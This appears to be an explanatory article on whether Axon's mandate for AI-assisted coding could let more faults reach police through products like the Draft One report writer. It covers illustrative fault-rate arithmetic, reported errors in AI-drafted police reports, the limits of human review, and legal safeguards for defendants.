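The number of faults that get through depends on how many changes developers make, how often a change contains a fault, and how many faults the checks catch. This table uses invented figures to show how these factors combine.

| Per month | Before | Twice the changes | Twice the changes, better checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
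| Changes with a fault | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of faults caught | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Faults that reach police | 10 | 20 | 8 |

If Axon's developers introduced 100 faults a month, for example, and checks caught 90% of them, ten would reach the police. Doubling the number of code changes would raise that to 20, assuming the same number of faults per change and equally good checks. To keep it at ten, Axon would have to catch 95% of faults. If tired reviewers caught only 85%, 30 faults a month would reach the police.

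Faster development also brings faster repairs. Suppose a fault spoils 50 reports a day. It will spoil 1,500 reports if Axon takes 30 days to fix it, but only 500 if AI cuts that to ten days. Axon could then let through twice as many faults and still spoil fewer reports. But fixing the software doesn't correct reports that officers have already signed. Someone has to find those reports and tell the prosecutors and defence lawyers.

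Code review would also miss many of Draft One's known weaknesses. A draft report can contain a misheard name or an invented gun even when the software works as its programmers intended. Axon can find these errors by testing the product on realistic recordings. A rushed release is therefore most dangerous when it cuts short bias testing or early access, even if colleagues have reviewed every line of code.

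### Who bears the harm?

People whom a police tool describes wrongly can't switch to a different one, as a police department can when a tool wastes its officers' time. Aramis Ayala, who heads the prosecutors' network Fair and Just Prosecution, said that AI-generated reports had already included officers who weren't present and attributed actions to the wrong people, and that prosecutors use these reports to make "life-altering decisions". It's unclear from the statement how many of these errors came from Axon's products, or how many led to a charge.

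Axon's business does suffer when harm becomes public. Police in Anchorage and Manchester dropped Draft One, and the Los Angeles City Council delayed the trial of Axon's plate readers. Axon therefore has a commercial reason to avoid errors, but mainly those its customers notice. If Draft One makes a suspect sound slightly guiltier and the suspect pleads guilty, the police department has no reason to complain.

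Axon's other answer is that a person always makes the final decision. In 2025 Kunins told Police1, a news site for police officers, that human involvement and constant vigilance would keep the AI from inventing facts. Human review catches some errors, but the police supervisors in Adams's experiment approved AI-assisted reports as often as other reports, despite rating them less accurate.

Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's old ethics board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". California's requirement to keep the first draft of an AI-written report, for example, protects defendants however quickly Axon develops its products and whether or not it listens to its advisers.

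### Is there a link between the mandate and a known fault?

No evidence ties Axon's AI mandate to a fault in any of its products. The errors that Forbes reported in July 2026 came from a test of Form One, but the mandate's start date is unknown, so nobody outside Axon can say whether it applied when engineers built the tool. Even if it did, it might not have caused the errors, because speech recognition software often gets names wrong even when its developers take their time.

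The "left" and "fled" problem is even less likely to have come from the mandate. Axon found it while developing Draft One, which it announced in April 2024. The reorganisation that Isner linked to Axon's wider use of AI tools came more than a year later.

The Taser drone episode is a better reason for concern, though it had nothing to do with AI-written code either. Smith wanted to act quickly after a tragedy, and Axon bypassed its own advisers. A productivity target could put similar pressure on a product manager deciding whether to wait another month for test results.

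Axon could settle much of this question with its own records. For each serious fault customers found, it could publish when the fault entered the product, whether AI wrote the code, who reviewed it and which tests it passed. If it also compared the number of these faults per release before and after the mandate began, outsiders could see whether faster development had weakened the checks.
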